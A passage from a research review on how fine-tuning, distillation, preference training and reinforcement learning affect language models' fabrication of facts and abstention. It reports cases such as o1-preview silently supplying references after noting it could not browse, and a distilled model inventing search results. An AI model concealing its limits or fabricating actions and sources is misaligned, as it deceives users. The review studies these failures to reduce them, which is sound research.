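Dang and colleagues provide some evidence that the facts remain in the model. Their method, KnownPatch, trains on unknown facts first and adds a small number of known ones at the end. When known examples made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on the Wikidata questions was slightly higher. A model trained on the same examples in shuffled order did clearly worse, so the benefit came from the order.

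The method also reduced errors about attributes missing from the final batch. Showing the model some people's universities, for example, can't teach it other people's birth years. If that training restores the birth years, they were probably still stored. This is consistent with either a habit of guessing that the final batch corrects or interference that disrupts retrieval, but not with permanent erasure, at least for most of the lost facts.

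The team connects the recovery to attention, which returned to people's names as accuracy rose. Zucchet and colleagues found almost no change in attention when their own model lost its facts. They then reproduced the damage in a tiny network without attention. It had a single hidden layer of 256 units and learned to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible answers. Training it on new pairs quickly disrupted the old ones.

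The damage therefore does not require changes in attention, though they may add to it in some models. The tasks also differed, as Zucchet and colleagues continued training their model on biographies, whereas Dang and colleagues trained theirs to answer short questions. A short question with fixed wording may make it easier for a model to learn to ignore the name.

### Confident answers about strangers

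Before any fine-tuning, Zucchet and colleagues' model was already overconfident about people it had never seen. During pre-training, its loss on 16,000 of these people rose above the loss it would have had by predicting each birthplace or employer at its overall frequency. It did worse than this baseline because it put too much probability on particular wrong answers.

The associative memory may explain how a model can answer confidently about people it doesn't know without being trained to guess. A new name has no stored answer, but its key overlaps with the keys of people the model knows, so the matrix returns a mixture of their answers. If one answer dominates, the model sounds confident. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing more people would bring the keys closer together and make unfamiliar people harder to distinguish, but they left this to future work.

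This overconfidence may also explain why the model of Zucchet and colleagues lost old facts so early in fine-tuning, before it had learned much about the new people. The model began with confident wrong answers about the new people, so training first had to reduce that confidence. If old and new names share weights, reducing it also makes the model less confident about people it knew. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, recall of old facts declined as the model learned new ones.

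The model's loss on the people it had learned about earlier rose almost to that of a model that knows only how common each detail is overall, although the first model still got some of their details right. This looks like learned guessing, but interference could have caused it, so the two explanations may be less distinct than their names suggest. In the same study, further training on people the model had seen only a few times did not cause this damage, and it raised accuracy on those people from about 50% to nearly 70%.

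### An experiment that would separate them

A decisive experiment would teach a model to guess without giving it any facts to memorise. Researchers could fine-tune one base model on known questions, a fixed number of refusals and 10,000 questions about invented places such as Bergadena. In one version, each place would always have the same country. In another, they would draw a new country from the same list every time the question came up. Guessing would be equally useful at first in both versions, but the model could later memorise the answers only if the countries were fixed.

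According to the associative-memory formula, the redrawn answers should do little lasting damage, because the pushes towards different countries cancel on average once the model assigns each country a probability equal to its frequency in the list. A control run would leave out the invented places. The researchers could also make two countries, say Greece and Peru, far more common than the rest to see whether the model's guesses follow the training frequencies.

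They would then test each model on real places it could locate before fine-tuning, such as Milan, and real places it never could, such as Benedict, counting refusals separately from wrong answers. If fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering, the models should refuse less often about places like Benedict in both versions, and the locations they invent should often be Greece or Peru. If storing new facts damages old ones, recall of places like Milan should fall mainly when the countries are fixed, and keep falling as the model memorises them. If it falls just as much when the countries are redrawn, guessing has spread to facts the model knows.

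When the model gets facts about a place wrong, the researchers could check whether it still completes the passages those facts came from, as Calderon and colleagues did, and whether training on a final batch of unrelated known facts restores the correct answers. If the model fails both tests, it has probably lost the facts.

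## Training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers

In most of the experiments so far, the training answers came from people or databases. Many developers instead have a stronger language model write them, which is faster and cheaper. Researchers call this distillation, or imitation if the stronger model belongs to another company. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student.

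Schulman and Goldberg expected this practice to cause fabrication. Schulman's example was Alpaca, whose training answers came from a version of GPT-3.5. According to The Decoder, he predicted that a smaller network trained on such answers would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more often. Goldberg pointed out that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning partly to teach its models to abstain when they don't know an answer. He did not expect a weaker model to learn this by copying a stronger model's answers, because the stronger model abstains where its own knowledge runs out, and the weaker model knows a different set of facts.

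### Four combinations of knowledge

| | Student has stored the fact | Student has not stored the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher knows and answers | Student learns to give the fact it has stored | Student learns to invent an answer |
| Teacher doesn't know and abstains | Student learns to withhold a fact it has stored | Student learns to abstain when it should |

The bottom row assumes that the teacher's answer is "I don't know." If the answer is a guess instead, the student learns to contradict a fact it has stored (left column) or to make up an answer (right column).

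Human annotators who can look up facts seldom leave a question unanswered, so human-written data consist mostly of answers. A teacher model sometimes declines to answer, and training on those responses risks teaching the weaker model to withhold facts it knows.

Suppose a training set has 100 questions. Both models know the answers to 50, only the teacher knows 30, only the student knows 5, and neither knows the remaining 15. The student doesn't know 45 of the answers, and the teacher abstains on 15 of those. On Kang and colleagues' account, the student would then learn to abstain a third of the time when it doesn't know an answer, and otherwise to name something plausible. If the labels had been based on the student's own knowledge, it would have learned to abstain on all 45. The problem gets worse as the teacher knows more, because it abstains less. If the teacher knew all 100 answers,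 the training set would contain no abstentions.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In an early test of imitation, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B version of GPT-2 and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, on ChatGPT's replies. The main training set combined about 50,000 dialogues that users had shared online, 27,000 replies from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

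About 70 crowd workers compared the students' replies to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the students' replies as equal or better. The students had closely copied ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 classified 57% of the original LLaMA's replies as authoritative in tone. After training on 20 million tokens of imitation data, the share was 99%, compared with 98% for ChatGPT. On prompts where ChatGPT wrote a list, the share of student replies with a list rose from 13% to 81% with the largest amount of data.

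However, factual accuracy fell on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers. LLaMA 7B dropped from 17% to 10% and LLaMA 13B from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. The student model's reply has the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content is completely wrong.

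This looks like what Schulman predicted, but the experiment can't confirm it. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The scoring required an exact match, so a correct but wordy reply could have counted as an error. The team also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 7B model to 22% and the 13B model to 27%, so copying a stronger model's factual answers does not always lower accuracy. The models may already have stored many of these facts and learned from the examples to state them briefly.

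The test also did not measure how often the students declined to answer, so it could not show whether training made them decline less often. The paper advises developers not to teach a model new knowledge by having it imitate a better one, but it bases this advice on arguments by Schulman, Gao and Goldberg, and its experiments did not test it.

### Labels from a larger model

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, counted refusals as well as wrong answers. They had LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B each answer the training questions from TriviaQA. If a model's reply contained a correct answer, they used it as the label, and otherwise they used "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7B model on either its own labels or the 13B model's. Since they had removed the wrong answers, the 13B teacher behaved like the honest one in the table, and the two training sets differed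 mainly in which questions were labeled "I don't know".

They tested the student on 17,524 new questions after each of five epochs. These are the averages of the five counts:

| Source of the labels | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The 13B model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Training on the larger model's labels more than doubled the student's wrong answers, and Wee and Baghdadi conclude that this confirms the hypothesis. But the student also declined roughly 1,574 fewer questions, and its right and wrong answers each rose by about 787. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 91% to 84%. Whether this is worse overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a refusal.

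The even split also suggests that the 7B model's own labels made it too cautious. Wee and Baghdadi seem to have taken one reply per question, so a fact the model could recall only sometimes might easily have been labelled "I don't know".

They also acknowledge that the 13B model's labels probably contained fewer refusals, because it knew more of the answers. The student might therefore have answered more often just because it was trained on fewer refusals. To check, they could have replaced randomly chosen refusals in the 7B model's labels with true answers until both sets had the same number of refusals. The results also varied considerably between epochs. The model trained on the 13B model's labels gave 2,150 wrong answers after the fourth epoch and 1,134 after the fifth. Still, it gave more wrong answers at every epoch than the model trained on the 7B model's labels, as the two-by-two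 table predicts.

### Students of reasoning models

Imitation has since worked much better for mathematics than it did for facts in 2023. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of solutions from OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one more than o1-preview, an early version of o1. Developers now often build small reasoning models by training them on the written reasoning of larger ones.

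*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared such students with models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning. It tested the models on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, a harder set whose creators chose factual questions that were difficult for GPT-4. The models had to answer from memory, and another language model graded their answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for each reasoning model and the model it was compared with.

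| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
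| | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |

Every distilled model lost accuracy, by between 0.4 and 9.6 points averaged over the two tests. But copying a better-informed teacher can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained only by reinforcement learning had no teacher to copy and lost more on average. The distilled models' training text was also probably mostly mathematics and code, which would contain few obscure facts that only the teacher knew.

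The gains in the last group are hard to compare with the losses in the other two. Yao and colleagues compared the distilled models with base models, but they compared DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4-Z1-9B with models that had already been fine-tuned. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the model with its reasoning on and off, which mainly measures the benefit of reasoning before an answer, not the effect of training. In the last group, they compared only GLM-4-Z1-32B with a base model, and it gained 0.6 and 2.7 points. The groups also differ in size, data and developer because the team used released models instead of training its own.

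Lower accuracy does not necessarily mean more fabrication either, because some reasoning models repeated the same thought until they ran out of space, without ever answering. Yao and colleagues found this repetition in 17.9% of a distilled Qwen model's failures on TriviaQA, compared with 5.8% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's.

Their measurements of confidence are more relevant to Gao's argument that a student copies its teacher's certainty. They asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of replies that agreed with the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B but only from 0.112 to 0.127 for the distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It also grew for DeepMath-Zero, which had no teacher. They also claim that distilled models partly lose their internal signal of uncertainty. Their evidence comes from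 a classifier trained to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct. However, nine of the classifier's ten accuracy figures are identical to the models' own scores on TriviaQA, and one of them is 15.5%, far below chance on a yes-or-no task. The table is probably a mistake, so the claim should be tested again.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also reports much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks, both for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and for models trained by reinforcement learning. In 200 cases from one benchmark, most errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. The paper suggests this is because the reward depends only on the final answer. That might explain errors in the teacher, but a distilled student never receives a reward, so it would have to copy the faulty reasoning from the teacher. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic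 Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether models that go through both SFT and reinforcement learning hallucinate more.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) argues that students copy overconfidence that their teacher acquired from its rewards. It examined questions that students had answered correctly by majority vote before distillation and got wrong afterwards. On factual questions, the students often still gave the right answer at least once in 16 attempts, but it was no longer their most common answer. The paper attributes this change to the copied overconfidence, but damage to the students' recall could also explain it. Because the students had known the answers before distillation, these cases don't show students inventing answers to questions that only their teacher could answer.

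### Searches the student cannot run

A teacher may also have abilities that the student lacks. Suppose a teacher with a search engine answers a question about a hamlet by saying that it checked the county's website and giving the address of the page. A student without a search engine can learn to write the same kind of sentence. When it gets a new question, the answer most like its training data describes a search that never happened. Gao's argument about imitation applies here because the student lacks information that the teacher had, namely the contents of the page.

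Huang and colleagues found this behavior in a student model in a separate experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 10,750 question-answer pairs in English and Chinese, made from about 5,000 of o1's mathematical solutions that they selected because o1 reflected on its own work in them. Accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed, from 10.58% to 10.41%, but on a general set of Chinese factual questions it fell from 69.08% to 62.65%. The team reports that the student tried to use search engines it had no access to and made up the results. They attribute much of the lost accuracy to these fabrications, but they give an example and don't report how often they occurred.

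The training data were all mathematics problems, so they probably contained few reports of searches for the student to copy. The student may instead have learned a general habit of checking its work. In mathematics, it can check by writing out another calculation, but checking a fact about a hamlet requires a source. Without one, the student could only write text that resembled a check. The same habit may also have helped it reject false assumptions in questions, where its score rose from 89.70% to 92.65%.

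*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) provides broader evidence on tool hallucination, such as calling a tool that does not exist. In its experiments, tool hallucination rose along with task performance, whether the improvement came from reinforcement learning, distillation or switching on a reasoning mode. Training on mathematics alone was enough to increase tool hallucination. The increase was most closely associated with reasoning itself. Switching on a reasoning mode involves no further training, so the effect does not require imitating a teacher, though imitation could still add to it.

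A model can also invent actions after working out that it cannot perform them. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a test in which OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not access web addresses, but it went ahead without telling the user. Any links it gave would have been recalled from memory or invented. This is closer to a lie than a student's bluff about an unknown county, because the model had already written down why it could not do what the user asked. It is also not purely imitation, because OpenAI trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning, according to its system card for o3 and o4-mini.

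The argument therefore extends naturally to missing abilities, but these studies don't show that copying a teacher's reports of its actions causes a student to invent its own. If it does, developers could deal with this more easily than with missing facts, because they know whether a student will have a search engine, whereas Goldberg's trainers could not tell which facts a model had stored. Developers can provide a search engine or delete the training answers that mention searches. Citations are harder to sort, because a student may have stored the title of a well-known book or the address of a popular website, and deleting every reference would also remove the ones it could have given correctly.

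## Preference training and reinforcement learning

Goldberg proposed reinforcement learning as the cure for fabrication. The model writes its own answer, and a scorer grades it. Goldberg uses the term for any method with an outside scorer, which would include preference training. If a model invents a film title, the title will usually be wrong and get a low score. A few lucky guesses may teach it to invent more, but he expected inventing answers to lower its scores in the long run. The model would then learn to rely on what it has stored, or to abstain.

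Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to know which facts the model has stored. But the model must sometimes abstain during training, because a scorer can't reward an answer the model never gives. Goldberg therefore suggested first using some supervised training to teach the model to say "I don't know". He would then give very high scores to correct answers, fairly low scores to abstentions and strongly negative scores to wrong answers, though he warned that the balance is hard to get right.

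### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns c points, a wrong answer w and an abstention a. If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, guessing earns p·c + (1 − p)·w on average. This is more than a when

p > (a − w) / (c − w)

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Guessing pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| +2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
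| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| +1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

Under the scheme in the top row, a model that is 50% sure loses half a point on average by guessing, so it should abstain. If abstaining also costs 3 points, guessing can never score worse than abstaining, so the model should always guess.

The threshold also depends on how often the scorer mistakes false answers for correct ones. Suppose it does so for a share e of them. If an answer marked correct gets +2, one marked false gets −3 and declining to answer gets 0, a false answer scores 5e − 3 points on average. When e is 30%, the threshold falls from 60% to 43%. When e is 60% or more, false answers lose no points on average, so guessing scores better than declining however unsure the model is.

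A scorer can also reject correct answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which studies abstention on short factual questions, notes that a valid answer can fail an exact-match test because the list of accepted answers omits it. If this happens to one correct answer in ten, the threshold for answering rises from 60% to 67%, which makes the model slightly too cautious.

All of this assumes the model can estimate p. A model that is 70% confident but right only half the time will guess under the scheme in the top row and lose points. Reinforcement learning may make these estimates worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

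### Teaching a model to guess or abstain

Kang and colleagues tested the schemes in the top two rows of the table. They trained Llama 2 7B on MMLU and TriviaQA with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm). On MMLU, they added a fifth option, E, for abstaining. Before PPO, they used supervised training to make the model choose E half the time on MMLU, or say "I don't know" to 40% of the TriviaQA questions, so that there would be some abstentions to score.

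Under both schemes, the model favoured the correct answer on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while the one that lost nothing increasingly abstained. Both results are consistent with the average score for a random guess among four options, −1.75 points, which is better than −3 and worse than 0.

Under SFT, the model's blind guesses copy the frequencies of the training answers, but under a reward, the blind guess is whichever fixed response scores highest on average. In the earlier example with 40% politicians, 30% actors and 30% journalists, the best guess is to answer "politician" every time, which earns −1 point on average. If abstaining earns 0, the model should abstain.

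These results support Goldberg's claim for short questions with an answer key. The same team had taught a model to abstain with supervised training, but they had to sort the questions by familiarity and relabel the unfamiliar ones. With rewards, the model learned the distinction from its own scores. The paper doesn't check whether the model began to abstain at the 60% threshold, so the experiment confirms the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

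### Reward models that lack the facts

A biography has no answer key, so developers usually score long answers with a reward model, which is typically a language model with gaps in its own knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to give 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones. Half the answers in the familiar training examples were correct. The answers in the unfamiliar examples were all correct in one training set and all incorrect in the other. As test questions became less familiar, scores moved towards 1 for models trained on the first set and towards 0 for those trained on the second, whether or not the answers were right.

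The knowledge gap can therefore reappear in the reward model. If people label obscure claims as true and the reward model can't verify them, it may learn to approve obscure claims in general. Kang and colleagues expected scores that are too high to do more harm than scores that are too low, because reinforcement learning trains the model to produce whatever scores well. Suppose each true claim adds 2 points, each false claim subtracts 3, and omitted claims add nothing. If the reward model estimates a 70% chance that an obscure claim is true, the claim adds half a point on average, and training encourages more like it. If only a fifth of such claims are true, each should have subtracted 2 points on average. A reward model that scores claims too low only causes the model to leave out some true details.

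They tested this on biographies and on plots of films and books, with two reward models built from Llama 2 7B. The "standard" one learned from answers by GPT-3.5, some of which contained true facts that Llama lacked. The "conservative" one learned from Llama's own answers to the same prompts. Because this reward model was built from the same model that wrote the answers, it had the same gaps in knowledge. The claims unfamiliar to it were therefore mostly false, and it learned to give such claims low scores. Both reward models learned from 10,000 answers labelled by FActScore, an automatic method that splits an answer into claims and checks each against retrieved text. FActScore was too slow and expensive to use as the reward during training.

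| Share of true claims | SFT | Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The standard reward model scored answers about unfamiliar subjects far too highly, but training with it still improved on SFT. The model trained with the conservative reward model made at least as many true claims as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, so it didn't gain accuracy just by saying less. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, it no longer described a dog living with a boy named Jimmy, but a series of short films featuring puppets. This was partly right, since the show did feature puppets.

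Part of the conservative model's advantage may instead come from style, because Llama wrote both its training text and the answers it scored. GPT-3.5, which wrote the other model's training text, probably has a different style. To separate the effect of style from that of unknown claims, researchers could train a third reward model on GPT-3.5's answers after removing the claims that Llama doesn't know.

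### What human rankings reward

In ordinary preference training, the scores come from people's choices between answers. According to The Decoder, Schulman saw two weaknesses in this method. A ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much, and raters often lack the information to check a claim, so they reward "what's convincing, what sounds right". The instructions to raters matter too. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when they collected training data for InstructGPT, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

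Even raters who usually prefer an honest "I don't know" to a false answer can train a model to guess at poor odds. In an invented example, raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, but prefer "I don't know" to a false answer only 60% of the time, because many false answers convince them. A reward model fitted to these choices with the σ formula scores the correct answer log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 points above the abstention, and the abstention log(0.6/0.4) = 0.4 points above the false answer. The guessing threshold is then 0.4/2.6, or about 16%. If the raters also preferred abstentions to false answers 90% of the time, the threshold would be 50%.

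### Longer answers and more errors

Preference training can also increase the number of false claims by making answers longer. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, then applied DPO with several kinds of preference pairs. For the ordinary pairs, the fine-tuned model itself judged which of its answers followed the instruction better. For the factual pairs, an automatic checker split several answers to the same question into claims, compared the claims with retrieved documents, and paired the most accurate answer with the least accurate.

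The win rate in the table is how often another model rated an answer above the ordinary DPO model's, across 805 varied instructions. The other columns are averages over biographies of 183 people.

| Training | Win rate | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| SFT, then DPO on ordinary pairs | 50.0% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| SFT, then DPO on factual pairs | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
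| SFT, then DPO on both | 51.7% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% |

Much of the harm from ordinary DPO came from longer answers. It made the biographies 22% longer and added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones to each. About 30% of the added claims were true, a much lower share than in the original text, probably because a model asked for more detail soon runs out of facts it knows well. The number of false claims also rose on two other sets of factual questions, although the share of true claims improved from 38.6% to 41.6% on one of them.

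Training on factual pairs alone reduced errors but made the model worse at following instructions. Using both kinds of pairs recovered the win rate and removed more than half of the false claims that ordinary DPO had added. When Lin and colleagues also changed the answers used in the SFT stage, false claims fell slightly further, to 28.5 per biography. The model had learned to write less about obscure people. When asked about the actor Marianne McAndrew, the model trained with ordinary DPO wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the one trained with all of these changes gave a fairly short answer.

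### Preferring answers the model could not have written

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to Schulman and Goldberg's concern. Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, with and without access to retrieved documents. On a separate set of test biographies, 55.4% of the model's claims were true with documents and 39.1% without. The team then used the document-based biographies as the preferred answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers.

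Although the preferred answers were more accurate on average, training on them lowered the model's share of true claims from 35.7% to 23.5%. False claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. In another run, both answers in each pair came from the unaided model, and the preferred one was chosen using FActScore. Training on these pairs raised the share of true claims from 37.9% to 41.6%.

The DPO loss pushes the model towards the preferred text and away from the rejected text, which suggests an explanation. The model can't recall the facts that came from the documents, but it may learn that the preferred biographies contain more specific details, and supply details of its own. Training also made the rejected text relatively less probable, including facts the model had recalled correctly. True claims per biography fell slightly, from 13.5 to 12.7.

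Preference training can therefore have the same problem as SFT if the preferred answers come from a writer who knows more than the model. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two runs began from different SFT models and the document-based text may have differed in style as well as content. But the gap between the models grew from only about two points at the start to 18 at the end.

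### The InstructGPT objection

The InstructGPT results that the reader eminorhan cited against Goldberg also count against the cure he proposed. A chart in the paper, as eminorhan read it, showed that the SFT models hallucinated less than both the base model, GPT-3, and the models after reinforcement learning. Another reader, tomatopuree, replied that the chart combines models of different sizes, and that the breakdown in the appendix shows SFT doing better on hallucination only for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, and only slightly.

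Ouyang and colleagues confirm that the chart combines results across model sizes because the datasets were small. For its hallucination measure, raters marked whether a model had made up information in closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt supplies the facts. By this measure, InstructGPT hallucinated 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Goldberg calls such requests text-grounded, and his argument excludes them. The chart is therefore poor evidence for or against his claim, whichever reader is right about the sizes.

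The same paper reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model has to answer them from memory. These are the percentages for the largest models, graded by automatic judges. "PPO" is the model after reinforcement learning, and "InstructGPT" is a version that also continued to train on ordinary text during that stage.

| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
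|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only: true | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Worked examples only: true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| With an instruction to decline unless certain: true | 43.8 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 61.0 |
| With an instruction to decline unless certain: true and informative | 24.2 | 20.6 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

With worked examples only, truthfulness improved after SFT and again after reinforcement learning. But almost half of the SFT model's true replies were uninformative, a category in which the judges would include "I have no comment". True but uninformative replies made up 24% of its answers, compared with 3% for GPT-3 and less than 1% for the PPO model. SFT apparently made this model more evasive, and reinforcement learning replaced the evasions with informative answers. This is evidence against the idea that SFT always removes abstention and reinforcement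 learning restores it.

The ranking also changes with the prompt. When the models were prompted to decline unless certain, InstructGPT gave fewer true replies than the SFT model. TruthfulQA mainly tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, which it may have stored very well, so it offers little evidence about questions like the location of Benedict, where the model has no stored answer to repeat.

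### Refusals across the stages of OLMo 3

Becker and colleagues do count refusals about obscure people in a more recent comparison. They tested the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published a version from each stage of fine-tuning. The comparison covers the model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer determines the reward. The test questions covered the same 500 biographies as in their own experiments, and WildHalu, a set of 500 other people, places and things.

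| Stage | Biographies refused | Biography score | True claims in the biographies it wrote | WildHalu refusals | WildHalu score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 34.7 | 30.7% | 7 | 75.6 |
| DPO | 200 | 66.3 | 45.7% | 25 | 76.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 72.4 | 51.8% | 29 | 78.4 |

The biography score rose by about 38 points, but every refusal counts as fully accurate. If the model had refused 229 people after the last stage and described the rest no better than before, the score would still have reached about 64, so roughly 29 of the 38 points come from refusals.

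The change was still an improvement. The total number of true claims rose slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860, even though the model wrote 220 fewer biographies, and false claims fell from roughly 10,500 to 4,500. Most of the improvement came with DPO, which increased errors in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The choice of preference pairs probably matters more than the method, and OLMo's pairs may have included refusals to describe unfamiliar people.

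On WildHalu, the model rarely refused at any stage and its score changed little. It may have learned a rule that applies only to people. Goldberg warned against this kind of shortcut, in which a model learns to avoid a type of question instead of recognising that it lacks the answer. Or it may have needed to refuse less often, since 78% of its WildHalu claims were already true after SFT. The stages also used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one method.

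### Grading that gives no credit for abstaining

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve models' mathematics and programming, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Saying "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks use the same scoring. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scale may rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

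"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two hypothetical models that are identical except that one always admits when it is unsure and the other guesses. The model that guesses would score higher on nearly every benchmark, so a developer who chose between them by those scores would choose the one that fabricates. Adding a few tests for hallucination wouldn't change this much while the main benchmarks continued to reward guessing.

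Kalai and colleagues would therefore change how existing benchmarks grade answers. Each question would state a confidence level t, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. Guessing would then raise the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.) Kang and colleagues' scheme of +2, −3 and 0 has the same ratio of penalty to reward as t = 0.6. Developers wouldn't have to agree on a single level, because a model that can judge its own confidence could adjust to the one stated in each question.

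This argument about incentives doesn't measure how much benchmarks have influenced the way developers train models, or how much fabrication would fall if the grading changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, claiming that training on human feedback rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, but it doesn't measure this either.

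Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how such a reward affects refusals. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every training problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that had no answer, such as problems with a key number missing.

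All four models refused less often after training. On one set of flawed word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. In another run, the team replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the model 1 point for refusing them. The table shows how often each model refused unanswerable questions after training with and without the unanswerable problems.

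| Model | Flawed word problems | Unanswerable factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |

Most of the models lost a few points of accuracy on ordinary mathematics, and the smallest learned to refuse reliably only once 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. When the share was 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

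Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but the reward used in training makes it more likely that they learned only to recognise questions that have no answer. Let u be the probability that a question has no answer, and p the model's chance of answering correctly if it does have one. The expected reward is u for refusing and (1 − u)·p for answering, so a model that is certain a question has an answer should always guess, however small p is. Benedict certainly has a location, so a model would get no reward for admitting that it doesn't know where Benedict is.

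The factual test doesn't settle the matter, because it used questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse factual questions in general would also have scored well. A better test would include answerable factual questions, some that the model could answer before training and some that it couldn't. The reward would also have to be higher for abstaining on an answerable question than for answering it wrongly, as it was in Kang and colleagues' scheme.

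## Fitting the training data to what the model knows

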